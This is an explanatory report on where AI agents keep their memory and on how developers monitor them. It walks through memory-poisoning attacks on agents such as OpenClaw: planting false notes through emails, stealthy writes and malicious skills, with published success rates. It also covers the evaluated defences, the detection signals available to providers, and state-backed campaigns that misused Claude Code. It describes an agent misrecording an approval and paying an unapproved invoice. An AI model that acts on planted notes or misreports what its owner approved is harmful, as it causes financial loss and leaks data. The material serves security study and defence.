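# Local-first agent memory and centralized safety monitoring

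## Agent memory and where it can be kept

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling other software. It reads an inbox, fills in a form or runs a command, then uses the result to choose the next step. *AI Agents and Memory*, a brief from the US think tank New America, lists an agent's usual parts as the model, an orchestrator that plans the steps, connections to outside tools, the credentials for logging in to them, and memory, which carries context from one session to the next. An agent with memory can go on applying a preference or a rule for months after its owner mentioned it, instead of starting every session blank.

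Where those months of notes are stored affects who can read them. Some agents keep them on a company's servers, while others keep them on the owner's laptop or phone, where the companies behind the model and the software cannot open them. Local storage protects some very personal material, but it also deprives those companies of much of the information they would use to detect that somebody has hijacked an agent, work out what happened, or reverse it.

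### What counts as memory

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, defines memory as the ability to keep, organise and selectively recall information across interactions. Because questions of privacy and safety concern the information itself, agent memory here means the information an agent stores in one session and loads in a later one, such as notes, preferences, rules and summaries.

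A model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, are also called memory. The survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025) separates this "parametric" memory from working memory (the context window, the text a model can take in at once) and from external memory, which is kept in outside storage until the software fetches it. *Learning to Remember* (2026) makes a similar main distinction, between information inside a model's parameters and information outside them, in text or a database. Agent memory is the kind kept outside the parameters. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) also distinguishes agent memory by function, since techniques that alter a model's internal state typically carry nothing from task to task and give the agent no way to form or retrieve a memory deliberately.

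Everyone who uses a model shares its weights, so the model provider (the company that runs or releases the model) can test them once, before release. Memory differs from owner to owner, so two copies of the same well-tested model can behave quite differently because of a text file the provider has never seen. But a text file is easy to fix, since anyone with access can open it and delete a line. *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, a guide from the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, warns that personal data usually can't be removed from a model that has been trained on it.

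A chat log also differs from memory. It records what the person and the agent wrote, while memory holds the model's interpretation of it. The difference is easy to see in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines, because its memory consists of plain text files. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the agent keeps dated daily notes and a shorter file, MEMORY.md, for lasting facts, preferences and decisions. MEMORY.md loads at the start of a session. The agent occasionally condenses the daily notes into it and removes outdated entries. Full session transcripts are separate, and the agent can search them only if the owner enables this, in which case the log also serves as memory.

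A line in MEMORY.md may be a summary of a summary, with no record of who first said it. The line can also remain after the conversation it came from is deleted. OpenAI warns ChatGPT users that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, and tells them to remove both.

### What "local-first" settles

*Local-first software* (Kleppmann, Wiggins and colleagues, 2019), from the research lab Ink & Switch, proposes a way to store data such as documents, drawings and task boards. In a cloud application such as Google Docs, the server has the authoritative copy and the laptop has a cache. In local-first software, the copy on the user's device is the primary one, and servers keep secondary copies to help with access from several devices. The paper sets out seven ideals for this kind of software: fast response, use on several devices, work without a network, real-time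 collaboration, data that outlasts the company, privacy by default, and user control.

"Local-first software" uses ownership to mean control rather than copyright, and it defines that control broadly: "no company should restrict what you are allowed to do". As a warning, it cites an incident in October 2017, when an automated system wrongly flagged several people's Google Docs files as abusive and locked them out. The paper also acknowledges that an owner with full control becomes responsible for backups and for defending against ransomware. Many people would accept that responsibility for a thesis or the raw footage of a film, which are the paper's examples. But agent memory, unlike a thesis, feeds a program that can send email and move money, so a careless owner has more to lose, and a malicious one can do more damage.

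For an agent, local-first memory means that the main copy is on the owner's device and can be used without a company's server. The agent itself may well still need a server. If its model runs in a data centre, the agent stops working when the network connection is lost, and only the memory files remain usable.

### Four questions, five arrangements

Systems with local memory can differ on nearly everything a safety team would care about. It helps to ask separately where the memory is stored, where the model runs, who holds the encryption keys, and who can write or delete memories.

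According to OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk*, sessions, memory files and settings stay on the machine that runs the Gateway, OpenClaw's always-on control program. Messages to a hosted model go to the company that runs it, and chat platforms such as Slack or Telegram store whatever passes through them. Switching to a local model keeps prompts local, but messages sent through chat platforms still leave the machine. EFF similarly warns that local models that can search the web can leak data through their tools. The Gateway can also run on a rented server, in which case the memory is stored there. OpenClaw also recommends backing up the memory files to a private repository, for example on GitHub. Kleppmann and colleagues noted in 2019 that GitHub stored repositories unencrypted, so an owner who follows this advice may well be giving a company a readable copy.

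Who holds the encryption keys is a separate question from where the data is stored. Apple's *iCloud data security overview* describes two settings for synced notes in its Notes app, both of which keep the notes on a server. By default, Apple holds the keys and can decrypt the notes for someone who has forgotten a password. With Advanced Data Protection on, only the user's trusted devices hold the keys, but Apple can still read some information about the notes, such as when the user last changed one.

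The agent writes its own notes and the owner can edit them, but they are seldom the only ones who can change the memory. Anthropic's Claude Science is a research application that customers install on computers they control. It encrypts sign-in tokens and some credentials but relies on the operating system's permissions to protect the rest of its local folder. Presumably any program running under the owner's account could change the memory. An outsider can also add to it indirectly, because text in an email can lead the model to store a note.

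With encrypted sync, a server passes memory between the owner's devices without being able to read it. According to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, Siri's settings and the personalisation behind its suggestions sync with end-to-end encryption, with keys held only on the user's devices. The requests themselves may still go to Apple's servers. Apple (2026) has since announced a rebuilt Siri whose conversation history syncs "privately" through iCloud, a term that doesn't specify who holds the keys. Proton's assistant Lumo keeps an encrypted chat history, while the servers process each question and then erase it.

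Encryption of this kind makes memory hard to build. *Towards Search, Memory, and More* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) describes how the chat service Tinfoil ran into this problem. While the key stayed on the user's device, Tinfoil's servers held only data they could not read, so they could not merge changes from two devices. Search or memory would have needed a large index on the user's side, and browsers have little room for one. Tinfoil now sends the key to sealed hardware and processes the data there. The hardware proves which software it runs and hides the data from the machine's operator. Memory was still on Tinfoil's roadmap in June 2026. Some machine has to handle the unencrypted text to summarise it and find the right note, and the designs differ in whose machine that is.

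A business that builds its own agent can also keep the memory in a cloud account it rents. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a feature for programmers who build on the Claude models, lets them store memory in files on disk, a database, cloud storage or encrypted files. The tool is "client-side", but the client is the programmer's application. A hobbyist may therefore keep the memory on a laptop, while a company with a support bot probably keeps it in the company's cloud account, and the people whose complaints the bot remembers hold none of it.

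| Arrangement | Where the memory sits | Where the model runs | Who holds the keys | Who can write or delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local model, local memory (e.g. OpenClaw with a local model) | Owner's device | Owner's device | Owner, if the files are encrypted at all | Owner, agent, other software on the device |
| Local memory, hosted model (e.g. OpenClaw with a company's model; the memory tool from Anthropic on a laptop) | Owner's device | Model provider's servers | Owner, if the files are encrypted at all | Owner, agent, other software on the device |
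| Encrypted sync (e.g. Siri personalisation from Apple) | Owner's devices, with an unreadable copy on a server | Device, company servers or sealed hardware | Owner's devices | Owner's devices; the company can discard its copy |
| Customer's own cloud account (e.g. the memory tool from Anthropic with a company database) | Storage the customer rents | Usually the model provider's servers | Customer or cloud operator, depending on the set-up | Customer's staff and application |
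| Provider's servers (e.g. ChatGPT from OpenAI) | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider; the user, through the controls on offer |

In central monitoring, a developer runs safety checks on the activity of many users, using records or signals it receives. These checks can use all of an agent's memory when the provider stores it, but they have no data when both the model and the memory are local, unless the device reports something. Local memory with a hosted model is less straightforward, as following one turn shows.

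### One turn with local memory and a hosted model

Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm runs an assistant on a laptop. The assistant's memory is stored in local files, and its model runs in a provider's data centre. In March, while summarising the inbox, the assistant reads an email from someone posing as the firm's paper supplier and stores a false note that this supplier's invoices are pre-approved. In June an invoice arrives in the supplier's name, and the assistant pays it. Security researchers call the March step memory poisoning, which means planting false or malicious content in an agent's memory so that it steers later sessions.

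If the assistant works as OpenClaw does, the June turn goes roughly like this:

1. The bookkeeper types a request to deal with today's invoices. On the laptop, the software reads MEMORY.md and the other standing files from disk and adds them to the request. By default it takes in up to 20,000 characters per file and 60,000 in all.
2. The software sends this bundle to the model provider. The false note leaves the laptop here, together with everything else in the part of the file that fitted.
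3. If the task calls for older notes, the model outputs a search request and the laptop runs the search. OpenClaw's *Memory search* describes a second way out for the data at this point. The search compares texts by means of embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for a text's meaning, and by default OpenAI computes them. Pieces of the notes can therefore reach OpenAI even when another company runs the model. An owner can avoid this by downloading a local embedding model of about 0.6 gigabytes.
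4. The provider returns the model's output, which is a request to open the invoice. The laptop opens it and sends the contents back with the conversation so far. The next output is a request to pay, and the laptop makes the payment.
5. The model outputs a short note that it has paid, and the laptop saves it to disk.

The March turn worked the same way. The laptop sent the email to the provider as part of a request, received the sentence about pre-approval as model output, and saved it. The sentence did not lose search ranking as it aged. An optional OpenClaw setting halves the search ranking of a dated note every 30 days, which would leave a three-month-old note at an eighth of its original weight, but MEMORY.md is exempt.

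Anthropic's memory tool sends less at the start. The system automatically instructs the model to view its memory directory before doing anything else. The customer's application returns a list of file names and sizes, and the model then requests the files it needs. In Anthropic's example, about a customer-service ticket, the directory has two files. The model opens the service guidelines but not the refund policies, so Anthropic receives only the name and size of the refund file.

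The Claude Science documentation gives the most detailed account of what data leaves the user's computer. Every request contains the conversation so far, including the user's prompts, the contents of files the model has read, command output, images and "recalled memory facts". The stored history, the files and the memory as a whole stay on the user's computer.

A local store therefore hides less from the model provider than the phrase suggests. In the invoice example, the provider received the email in March and the false note in June, but it never had the file that stored the note in between. To find out in June where the note came from, it would need the March request, which it may no longer have, depending on its retention terms. It cannot search other customers' notes for the same sentence or delete the entry. OpenClaw also lets its owners change models freely. If the bookkeeper had switched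 to another company's model in May, neither provider would have received both the email and the payment.

### The parties, and three ways to go wrong

The owner is the person or firm the agent works for. The model provider and the agent maker, which writes the software around the model, may be separate organisations. This report calls both "developer" where the difference does not matter. Anthropic is both for Claude Science, while OpenClaw's maker is a non-profit foundation that receives very little data. OpenClaw lists a daily update check that sends the software version, the operating system, the version of Node (the software that OpenClaw runs on) and the type of processor, but no prompts, messages or names of the models in use. The foundation is best placed to change how the memory works, but it does not see how people use it. The turns go to the model provider, which did not write the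 software.

The fraud on the bookkeeper is a compromise, in which an outsider changes what the agent remembers or does, against the owner's wishes. The owner is the victim and would welcome an inspection. A bookkeeper who has just lost money will hand over MEMORY.md, and the March email if it still exists. The obstacles are practical, because owners may not notice the compromise for months and may not know which of several hundred notes to check.

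Misuse is a different problem, because the owner uses the agent to harm others. The bookkeeper might be committing the fraud, for example, and keeping a list in the assistant's memory of firms to bill for paper that will never arrive. The adversary is now the owner, who controls the memory store, so a check that depends on the owner's cooperation will catch only careless owners. An owner can edit or wipe the notes before anybody looks, move them to another machine, or switch to a local model so that no provider sees the turns.

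Misbehaviour is when the agent acts against its instructions with no attacker involved. Suppose the bookkeeper told the agent to pay only invoices that a person had approved, then approved one invoice from a supplier in March. When the agent condensed its daily notes, it wrote that the supplier's invoices were approved, and in June it paid another one. This owner wants to know what happened as much as the fraud victim does, but the agent wrote the notes that would serve as evidence. It may also be able to reach other records, because OpenClaw's workspace folder is only the default location, and without sandboxing the agent can open files elsewhere on the machine.

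A fraud and an honest mistake could leave the same sentence in MEMORY.md, so the file alone may not show which one happened. OpenClaw advises that notes which affect later actions should record their source, their conditions and when they expire. It adds that memory "does not enforce policy", and points owners who need hard limits to approval settings and sandboxing. In the invoice case, requiring a person to confirm every payment could have prevented the loss without anyone reading the memory, provided the bookkeeper did not approve the payment without checking it.

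People who favour local memory don't want any company to be able to read, lose in a breach, train on or hand over a record of someone's health, money and friendships. EFF notes that police can often get data from a technology company with a subpoena or a search warrant, and that transcripts of AI chats have already appeared in court cases. New America's brief adds that end-to-end encryption stops protecting a message once an agent has it in plain text. If that is right, someone who can read an assistant's notes could learn what was in the encrypted messages it read.

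People who favour central monitoring want a developer to be able to notice when the same false note appears in the memory of many assistants, trace it to its source, and remove it before the assistants act on it. Anthropic, for instance, keeps requests to certain models for 30 days to support its safety work. Supporters of central monitoring also want checks that work even when the owner doesn't want to be monitored, which are much harder to build on a device the owner controls.

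## How an agent's stored memory is compromised

Memory poisoning generally has two phases with a gap between them. In the write phase, the agent reads something an attacker has prepared, such as an email or a web page, and saves part of it. In the trigger phase, perhaps months later, the owner makes an ordinary request, and the agent loads the saved text and acts on it. The bookkeeper's assistant, for example, saved the false note in March, and the loss came in June.

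### A write now, a trigger later

The write phase is a kind of prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into material that an agent will read, and the model follows them. Ordinary prompt injection works only while the attacker's text is in the model's context, but memory poisoning needs just one successful write. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways an agent saves something. A text can tell the agent to remember it. The agent may also have standing instructions to keep anything useful, it may condense a long session into notes, or it may turn a finished task into a procedure for next time.

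When the model selects what to store, the attacker's text needn't contain an instruction. A false statement written like an office policy may be enough, and filters have trouble detecting it. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection filters. The best one caught 84% of the attacks with recognisable patterns, such as commands or repetition, but only 42.5% of those that read like ordinary content.

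Security researchers demonstrated memory poisoning on the hosted memories of ChatGPT and Gemini before anyone had measured it systematically. Most of these demonstrations were proofs of concept that the companies then patched, according to *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026). To see how long a planted memory stays usable, Das and colleagues built a simulated email assistant and planted instructions that took effect only when the user mentioned a sensitive topic, such as tax or health. After 100 harmless sessions, the attack still succeeded in up to 100% of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 85% with GPT-5-mini. These figures are for a persistent attacker, since software had refined the attack emails over many attempts.

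The gap between the two sessions makes the attack hard to trace. The March session contains a completed inbox summary and no harm, while the June session contains a request from the owner and a note in the agent's own file. Connecting the two requires a record of where the note came from, and OpenClaw kept none when MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, investigated it in February. MITRE found that OpenClaw stored text from web pages, commands from the owner and output from third-party add-ons identically, with no trust level or expiry date. Some other memory systems are even harder to check because they keep notes in a database searched by embeddings, where a poisoned entry leaves no trace a user can inspect, according to Das and colleagues.

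### A live test on OpenClaw

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested a working copy of OpenClaw on a Mac Mini, connected to a live Gmail account, the payment service Stripe and the machine's own files. The researchers controlled every account, and Stripe ran in test mode, so no money moved. They wrote 12 scenarios. In six, the agent would leak private material, such as login keys, customer records or a passport scan. In the other six, it would take an action that is hard to reverse, such as refunding customers, deleting email or ending a contract.

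The researchers tested each of four models on 88 cases. In 12 of them, the agent's stored files were clean. In the other 76, the researchers had first tampered with one of three things: what the agent knew (MEMORY.md or the current conversation), its identity files (which hold its persona, its rules and the owner's profile), or its skills (add-ons containing instructions or code). An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action without asking for confirmation. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks, averaged over five runs.

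| State of the stored files | Average | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 24.6 | 10.0 | 25.0 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
| False knowledge | 74.4 | 44.2 | 80.8 | 83.3 | 89.2 |
| Altered identity files | 64.3 | 33.1 | 63.1 | 75.4 | 85.4 |
| Malicious skill | 68.3 | 55.4 | 57.7 | 71.5 | 88.5 |

In one scenario with clean files, the agent treated a batch of refunds as a serious financial step and asked for confirmation. After the researchers planted a false note saying the owner routinely issued such refunds, the agent issued them without asking.

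Half of the false-knowledge cases planted the falsehood in the same conversation, so they don't test stored memory. The results for MEMORY.md alone are worse. The models accepted the false entry in 75% to 100% of cases, and once it was in the file they acted on it in 80% to 100%. Opus 4.6 acted on only 40% of the falsehoods planted in conversation but on 80% of those in MEMORY.md, so that model, at least, seems more likely to act on a claim because it is in the memory file.

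In the write phase, the researchers delivered the false content as chat messages over Telegram, the channel an owner would use. The write rates therefore measure how readily OpenClaw saves content that appears to come from its owner. Getting a stranger's email into memory is harder. The choice of channel affects the trigger rates less, since a line in MEMORY.md looks the same however it got there.

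The best defence Wang and colleagues tried was a checklist that the agent runs through before any consequential action. With Sonnet 4.5, it cut the success rate of attacks through false knowledge from 89.2% to 17.5%, and of attacks through identity files from 85.4% to 9.2%. Malicious skills still succeeded 63.8% of the time, because the computer can run a skill's code without the model reading it. The checklist also had to be loaded at the start of each session. When the researchers only installed it, the agent rarely consulted it, and attacks through false knowledge succeeded 71.7% of the time.

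A simpler defence was to instruct the agent to show the owner any lasting change to its memory or identity files and wait for approval before writing it. Malicious writes fell from 87.0% to 5.0% on average. But legitimate writes, such as recording a refund policy, fell from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2%, depending on the model. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models cannot tell a malicious update from a legitimate one.

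Requiring approval may lose fewer useful notes than the results suggest. The researchers measured whether the file had changed, so a useful note still waiting for approval would count as blocked. An owner who answered the approval requests could presumably keep most of the useful notes, but would have to answer a great many requests and recognise a false note about a supplier among the true ones.

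### Why some agents are easier to poison

The agent software can matter as much as the model. Dash and colleagues tested OpenClaw and Nous Research's open-source agent Hermes on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, with 3,240 test cases. Malicious content reached memory in 34.25% of cases on OpenClaw and 66.67% on Hermes. Of those entries, 17.40% affected a later session on OpenClaw and 64.70% did on Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall attack success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

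Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to how freely each agent writes and retrieves memory. Hermes has a looser policy on what to save and condenses its notes once they reach 2,200 characters, which gives outside text more chances to enter. It loads its memory automatically at the start of every session. OpenClaw saves less and, in their account, retrieves memory only when the agent runs a search. That account fits OpenClaw's dated daily notes better than its MEMORY.md file, which loads without a search, so a false note in that file reaches the agent in much the same way as one in Hermes.

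*AutoRedClaw* (2026), which compares several agents, also suggests that an agent's software affects how easily its memory can be poisoned. With GPT-5.4 as the model, attempts to poison MEMORY.md succeeded in 70% of cases on OpenClaw but only 10% on another agent of the same family. Each rate is based on 30 cases, so the exact values are uncertain, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

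OpenClaw's full rate of about 5% shouldn't reassure its owners too much, because Dash and colleagues put malicious text from email, Slack and web content in a block labelled as untrusted. The agent might not get that much help in practice. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) ran OpenClaw and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on machines of the kind an owner controls. Their attacker could only publish a text, an image or a PDF and wait for the owner to ask the agent a question about it. OpenClaw saved the malicious rule in 73.7% of trials and Claude Code in 66.9%. In later sessions, the saved rule caused a leak of private data in 55.5% of trials on OpenClaw and 81.7% on Claude Code.

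Marking the source seems to have helped in that experiment too. OpenClaw saved the rule from plain text in 99.4% of trials, but from images in 54.5%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the agent is more likely to treat images and PDFs as untrusted because they pass through an extra tool. They also added a warning to the agent's instructions, which reduced malicious writes in many settings but gave little protection once the rule was in memory.

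### Writes the owner never hears about

An owner who sees the agent announce a strange new memory can delete it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, therefore set a stricter test that required an attack to get a false memory saved, leave no sign of it in the agent's reply, and change the agent's behaviour in a later session. They set up a working email server, put one malicious message among harmless ones, and wrote 108 cases covering risks such as financial loss and harm to health.

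A small language model, trained on an imitation agent, wrote the malicious emails and was tested on 56 cases it had not seen. When the agent checked the inbox as a scheduled background task, the attack met all three conditions in 87.5% of cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and Sonnet 4.6. When a user had asked for the inbox check, the rates were 75.0% and 48.2%. Five simpler, hand-written attacks never succeeded against either agent, so resistance to crude attacks is poor evidence that an agent is safe.

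The benchmark favours the attacker in one respect. Zhang and colleagues started with 200 false memories and kept the 108 that changed OpenClaw's behaviour when placed directly in its memory. The results are therefore better evidence of how often a harmful note can get in unnoticed than of how often a false note is harmful.

Asking the agent to list what it had checked and done cut the attack's full success rate from 75.0% to 1.8% on OpenClaw, and from 48.2% to 23.2% on the agent with Sonnet 4.6. But OpenClaw still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, and the owner would have to read the list to notice the entry and then remove it. Scheduled checks that run while the owner is away may not produce a reply to read.

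The type of storage made little difference to the attack's success. When Zhang and colleagues replaced OpenClaw's memory files with Mem0, which keeps notes in a database searched by embeddings, the background attack still succeeded in 85.7% of cases.

### Newer models and fuller memories

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) report November 2026 results for GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, with five open-source memory systems. They planted one malicious text in the first session of a series, then gave the agent ordinary work in areas such as travel and banking. The text influenced 8% to 21% of the later tasks, depending on the memory system, and 9% to 46% after another model had refined it for each system.

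The planted content also spread. An agent that follows a false rule may record that it did so, and that record then supports the rule as a precedent. In 37% to 63% of the cases where content planted by the refined attacks resurfaced in a later session, it came from entries written or altered after the original attack, so deleting the first bad entry would not have been enough.

A longer history weakened the attack. Yang and colleagues repeated the test on memories that already held about 50 harmless conversations, which is closer to an assistant someone has used for months. The planted text then influenced at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none on the system Letta, because there was more old material to choose from when the system searched for relevant notes. But a low rate per task can still add up over a test run, and on the system Memora, 45% of runs included at least one affected task.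 A single error, such as a bookkeeping assistant paying the wrong invoice, may be enough to cause harm.

### Remembering a claim without acting on it

An approval rule stops the agent from learning freely, and a filter works only if it recognises the malicious text. In *ZoneClaw*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose letting the agent save a claim without letting it guide the agent's actions. In a preliminary test, they gave OpenClaw's memory a harmless habit of adding a short risk review to documents. The agent added the review in 14 of 30 office tasks, although no user had asked for it. OpenClaw loads all its memory files with equal standing, so anything in them can work as an instruction.

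ZoneClaw divides an agent's memory into three zones. A policy zone holds fixed rules that define each zone's purpose. A trusted zone holds facts that the owner has admitted or that the system has checked against approved sources. Everything from outside goes into an untrusted zone, together with a record of its source.

The design also splits the agent into four processes with different permissions:

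- The observer reads emails and web pages and saves claims to the untrusted zone, but cannot act on the outside world.
- The gatekeeper compares those claims with the policy and trusted zones. It alone can move a claim into the trusted zone.
- The planner breaks the owner's request into steps, without reading the untrusted zone.
- The executor carries out the steps, also without reading the untrusted zone.

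In the bookkeeper example, the sentence about pre-approved invoices would sit in the untrusted zone, with the March email listed as its source. The process that pays invoices would receive it only if the gatekeeper found support for it in material the attacker could not directly edit.

Ma and colleagues tested four attack scenarios on four models. Two made the agent secretly copy messages to the attacker, and two steered it to a false source of information. Without a defence, 372 of 480 attacks succeeded. With the ZoneClaw defence, six succeeded, and the agent still completed the owner's task in 458 of the 480 trials. All six successes involved the Chinese models GLM-5.2 or Qwen3.7-Plus, rather than Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5.

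In a separate test, the gatekeeper promoted all the harmless facts in all 30 trials and never promoted the malicious instruction, so it was not simply refusing everything. Attackers who knew the design and planted fake approvals or split their instruction into innocent-looking pieces failed in all 30 attempts.

This design has the best results of any defence described here, and it doesn't require a company to read anyone's memory. The agent maker would only have to ship it. However, the results come from the team that built the design and cover only a handful of scenarios. The prototype also enforces the zones only through each process's instructions and tool permissions, with no barrier in the operating system, so another program running under the owner's account could presumably still write directly to the trusted zone.

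### Does local storage remove the attack surface?

*SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents a memory system that keeps everything in a database on the user's machine. Bhardwaj says this design entirely eliminates the "cloud-mediated attack surface", since memories never cross a network and no remote agent can write to the store unless the user starts a tool that does so.

When an agent's memory is stored locally, there is no storage company for an attacker to break into, and no other customer's data sits in the same database, although a hosted model still receives the notes it uses. Local memory can still be poisoned. Wang and colleagues poisoned an OpenClaw agent whose files were on a Mac Mini, and the agents that Huang and colleagues poisoned also ran in local environments. The attacker did not need access to the store, because the owner's own agent wrote to it. In the email attacks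 by Zhang and colleagues, the user had only asked the agent to check the inbox or scheduled a check.

Bhardwaj lists this route, in which an agent reads outside content and then stores it, as one of three kinds of poisoning. The system's main defence is a trust score for each agent that writes to the database. In simulations, well-behaved agents ended with a score of about 0.95 and a malicious one with 0.05. But an email attack works through an agent with a good record. The system also logs which agent wrote each entry, but in the bookkeeper's case it would log the assistant rather than the email the assistant had read.

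Local storage can even give attackers more ways to reach an agent. MITRE describes a researcher who found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed on the public internet and could read stored credentials and give the agents commands. Professional administrators might have blocked public access to those panels, but an owner who installs an agent at home takes on that job, usually without knowing it.

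### Is a central store worse?

Bhardwaj also argues that shared infrastructure multiplies the damage, because one compromised agent's memories can affect many other users. This is hard to dispute for theft, since someone who breaks into a company's memory store could copy the notes of millions of people, while someone who breaks into a laptop gets one person's. An intruder who could write to the central store might also poison all those memories at once.

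Bhardwaj's main example of hosted memory poisoning, an attack on Gemini, shows planted instructions lasting from one session to the next, not spreading between customers. In such attacks, malicious content enters a user's memory through something the assistant reads, as it does when the memory is on a laptop. Spreading is a greater risk when several people deliberately share one memory, as a team might. *PerMIT* (2026) notes that shared memory can contaminate other users even without an attacker. Giving each person a separate memory addresses that problem, and a company can do this on its own servers.

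Storing memory on many separate laptops doesn't prevent mass attacks either, because the laptops run the same software. An attacker can send one email to thousands of people, and the emails that Zhang and colleagues generated worked unchanged on several different agents. Attackers can also use add-ons. MITRE reports that researchers published a proof-of-concept malicious skill for OpenClaw, which reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. The researchers had exploited flaws in the skill registry to make the skill look trustworthy, so the count may overstate real installations, but an owner choosing a skill would have seen the same misleading signals.

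The two arrangements differ more in what happens after somebody discovers the attack. A company that hosts the memory can patch its service for everyone at once and search every account for the planted sentence. When the memories are on laptops, each owner has to install the patch and also find and remove any false notes already in MEMORY.md, because the patch does not remove them. Local storage therefore protects well against mass theft but offers little protection against mass poisoning.

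## Detection without access to the memory

A company that cannot read an agent's memory may still detect a problem. Detection here means recognising, from any signal, that an outsider has compromised the agent, that its owner is misusing it, or that it is misbehaving. The signal only has to justify a closer look. Working out what happened comes later and usually takes more evidence.

### Four places to notice harm

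The fraud on the bookkeeper would leave traces in several places. In March, security software on the laptop could detect the change to MEMORY.md. In June, the model provider would receive a request containing both the invoice and the false note, and the bank would receive an instruction to pay an account the firm has never used. Eventually, the real paper supplier may tell the firm that it never sent the invoice.

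Requests to a hosted model carry the most information. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visibility into AI Agents* that a company running an agent or its model for users can see the inputs and outputs by default. Even when memory is stored locally, those inputs include the notes the agent loads for a task. Running the model locally removes this source. In *Why Local AI Agents Are Creating a New Governance Blind Spot*, Underhill (2026) quotes an executive at the security vendor Arms Cyber warning that local models can work without producing network traffic, calls to a provider or logins.

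Outside services see what an agent does to them, wherever it keeps its memory. A bank sees payments, and a website under attack sees the attack. But each service sees only its own dealings with the agent, so the bank knows a payment's amount and account number but doesn't know about the March email.

Security software on the device can watch which files an agent opens, even offline. But according to the Arms Cyber executive, such software mostly looks for malicious behaviour and does little to monitor legitimate AI programs. A security vendor has an interest in pointing out gaps, but this gap matches the bookkeeper's case, where a trusted program edited its own notes. An owner who misuses an agent can also switch off the security software, unless an employer controls the machine.

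Users and victims can send reports under every arrangement, but these usually arrive after the harm, and only if somebody notices it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that took over WhatsApp accounts and suppressed read receipts so that victims would not notice it copying their messages.

| Arrangement | Requests to a hosted model | Actions at outside services | Security software on the device | Reports |
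|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local model, local memory | No | Yes | Yes, if the owner leaves it on | Yes |
| Local memory, hosted model | Yes, with the notes the agent loads | Yes | Yes, if the owner leaves it on | Yes |
| Encrypted sync | Only if the model runs on servers whose operator can read requests | Yes | Yes, if the owner leaves it on | Yes |
| Customer's own cloud account | Yes, if a provider hosts the model | Yes | On the customer's servers | Yes |
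| Provider's servers | Yes, and the whole memory | Yes | Only for what the agent does on the device | Yes |

Moving the memory onto the owner's device therefore weakens a provider's monitoring much less than moving the model there would. The difference depends on what the provider can do with the requests.

### Ordinary central monitoring

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company monitors ChatGPT. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave, using classifiers (models that sort content into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. Trained reviewers read flagged conversations in context, along with any relevant pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, pass the case to investigators or ban the account. OpenAI may also ban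 the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. If a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

Anthropic uses classifiers to catch dangerous requests as they arrive, and analyses patterns of misuse afterwards. Between March 2025 and March 2026, it banned 832 accounts that its automated safeguards and investigators had found breaking its rules on cyberattacks.

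For Anthropic's most capable models, the company's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that no employee can read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot change. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Anthropic's *API and data retention* sets a two-year limit for flagged sessions.

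### Which records two investigations used

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The attackers' software cut each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and handed them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the attackers claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences.

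The attackers could not hide how long and how intensively they worked. According to Anthropic, this sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Investigators used the tempo of operations, the volume of requests and patterns of activity to judge how much of the work the AI had done. At its peak the campaign ran several operations per second. The model took in far more data than it produced as text, a sign that it was analysing stolen material and not writing explanations for a person. Anthropic concluded that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Over ten days Anthropic mapped the campaign, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations.

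Much of this evidence is metadata, meaning the timing, number and size of requests. A company could keep it without keeping any content. Anthropic probably still needed the content to tell a hostile intrusion from the security testing the attackers claimed to be doing, and to identify whom to warn.

Anthropic caught the attackers' campaign because the work passed through its model, so it did not need to hold their agent memory. The attackers' software kept track of the campaign from one session to the next, and Claude recorded its findings in text files. Claude Code can run on a user's own machine, so these files were presumably on computers the attackers controlled.

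The 2026 report, which covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026, includes a similar case. A Chinese-speaking group saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions so it could resume each campaign where it had stopped. It targeted roughly fifty organisations before Anthropic banned its accounts and added monitoring to catch related activity.

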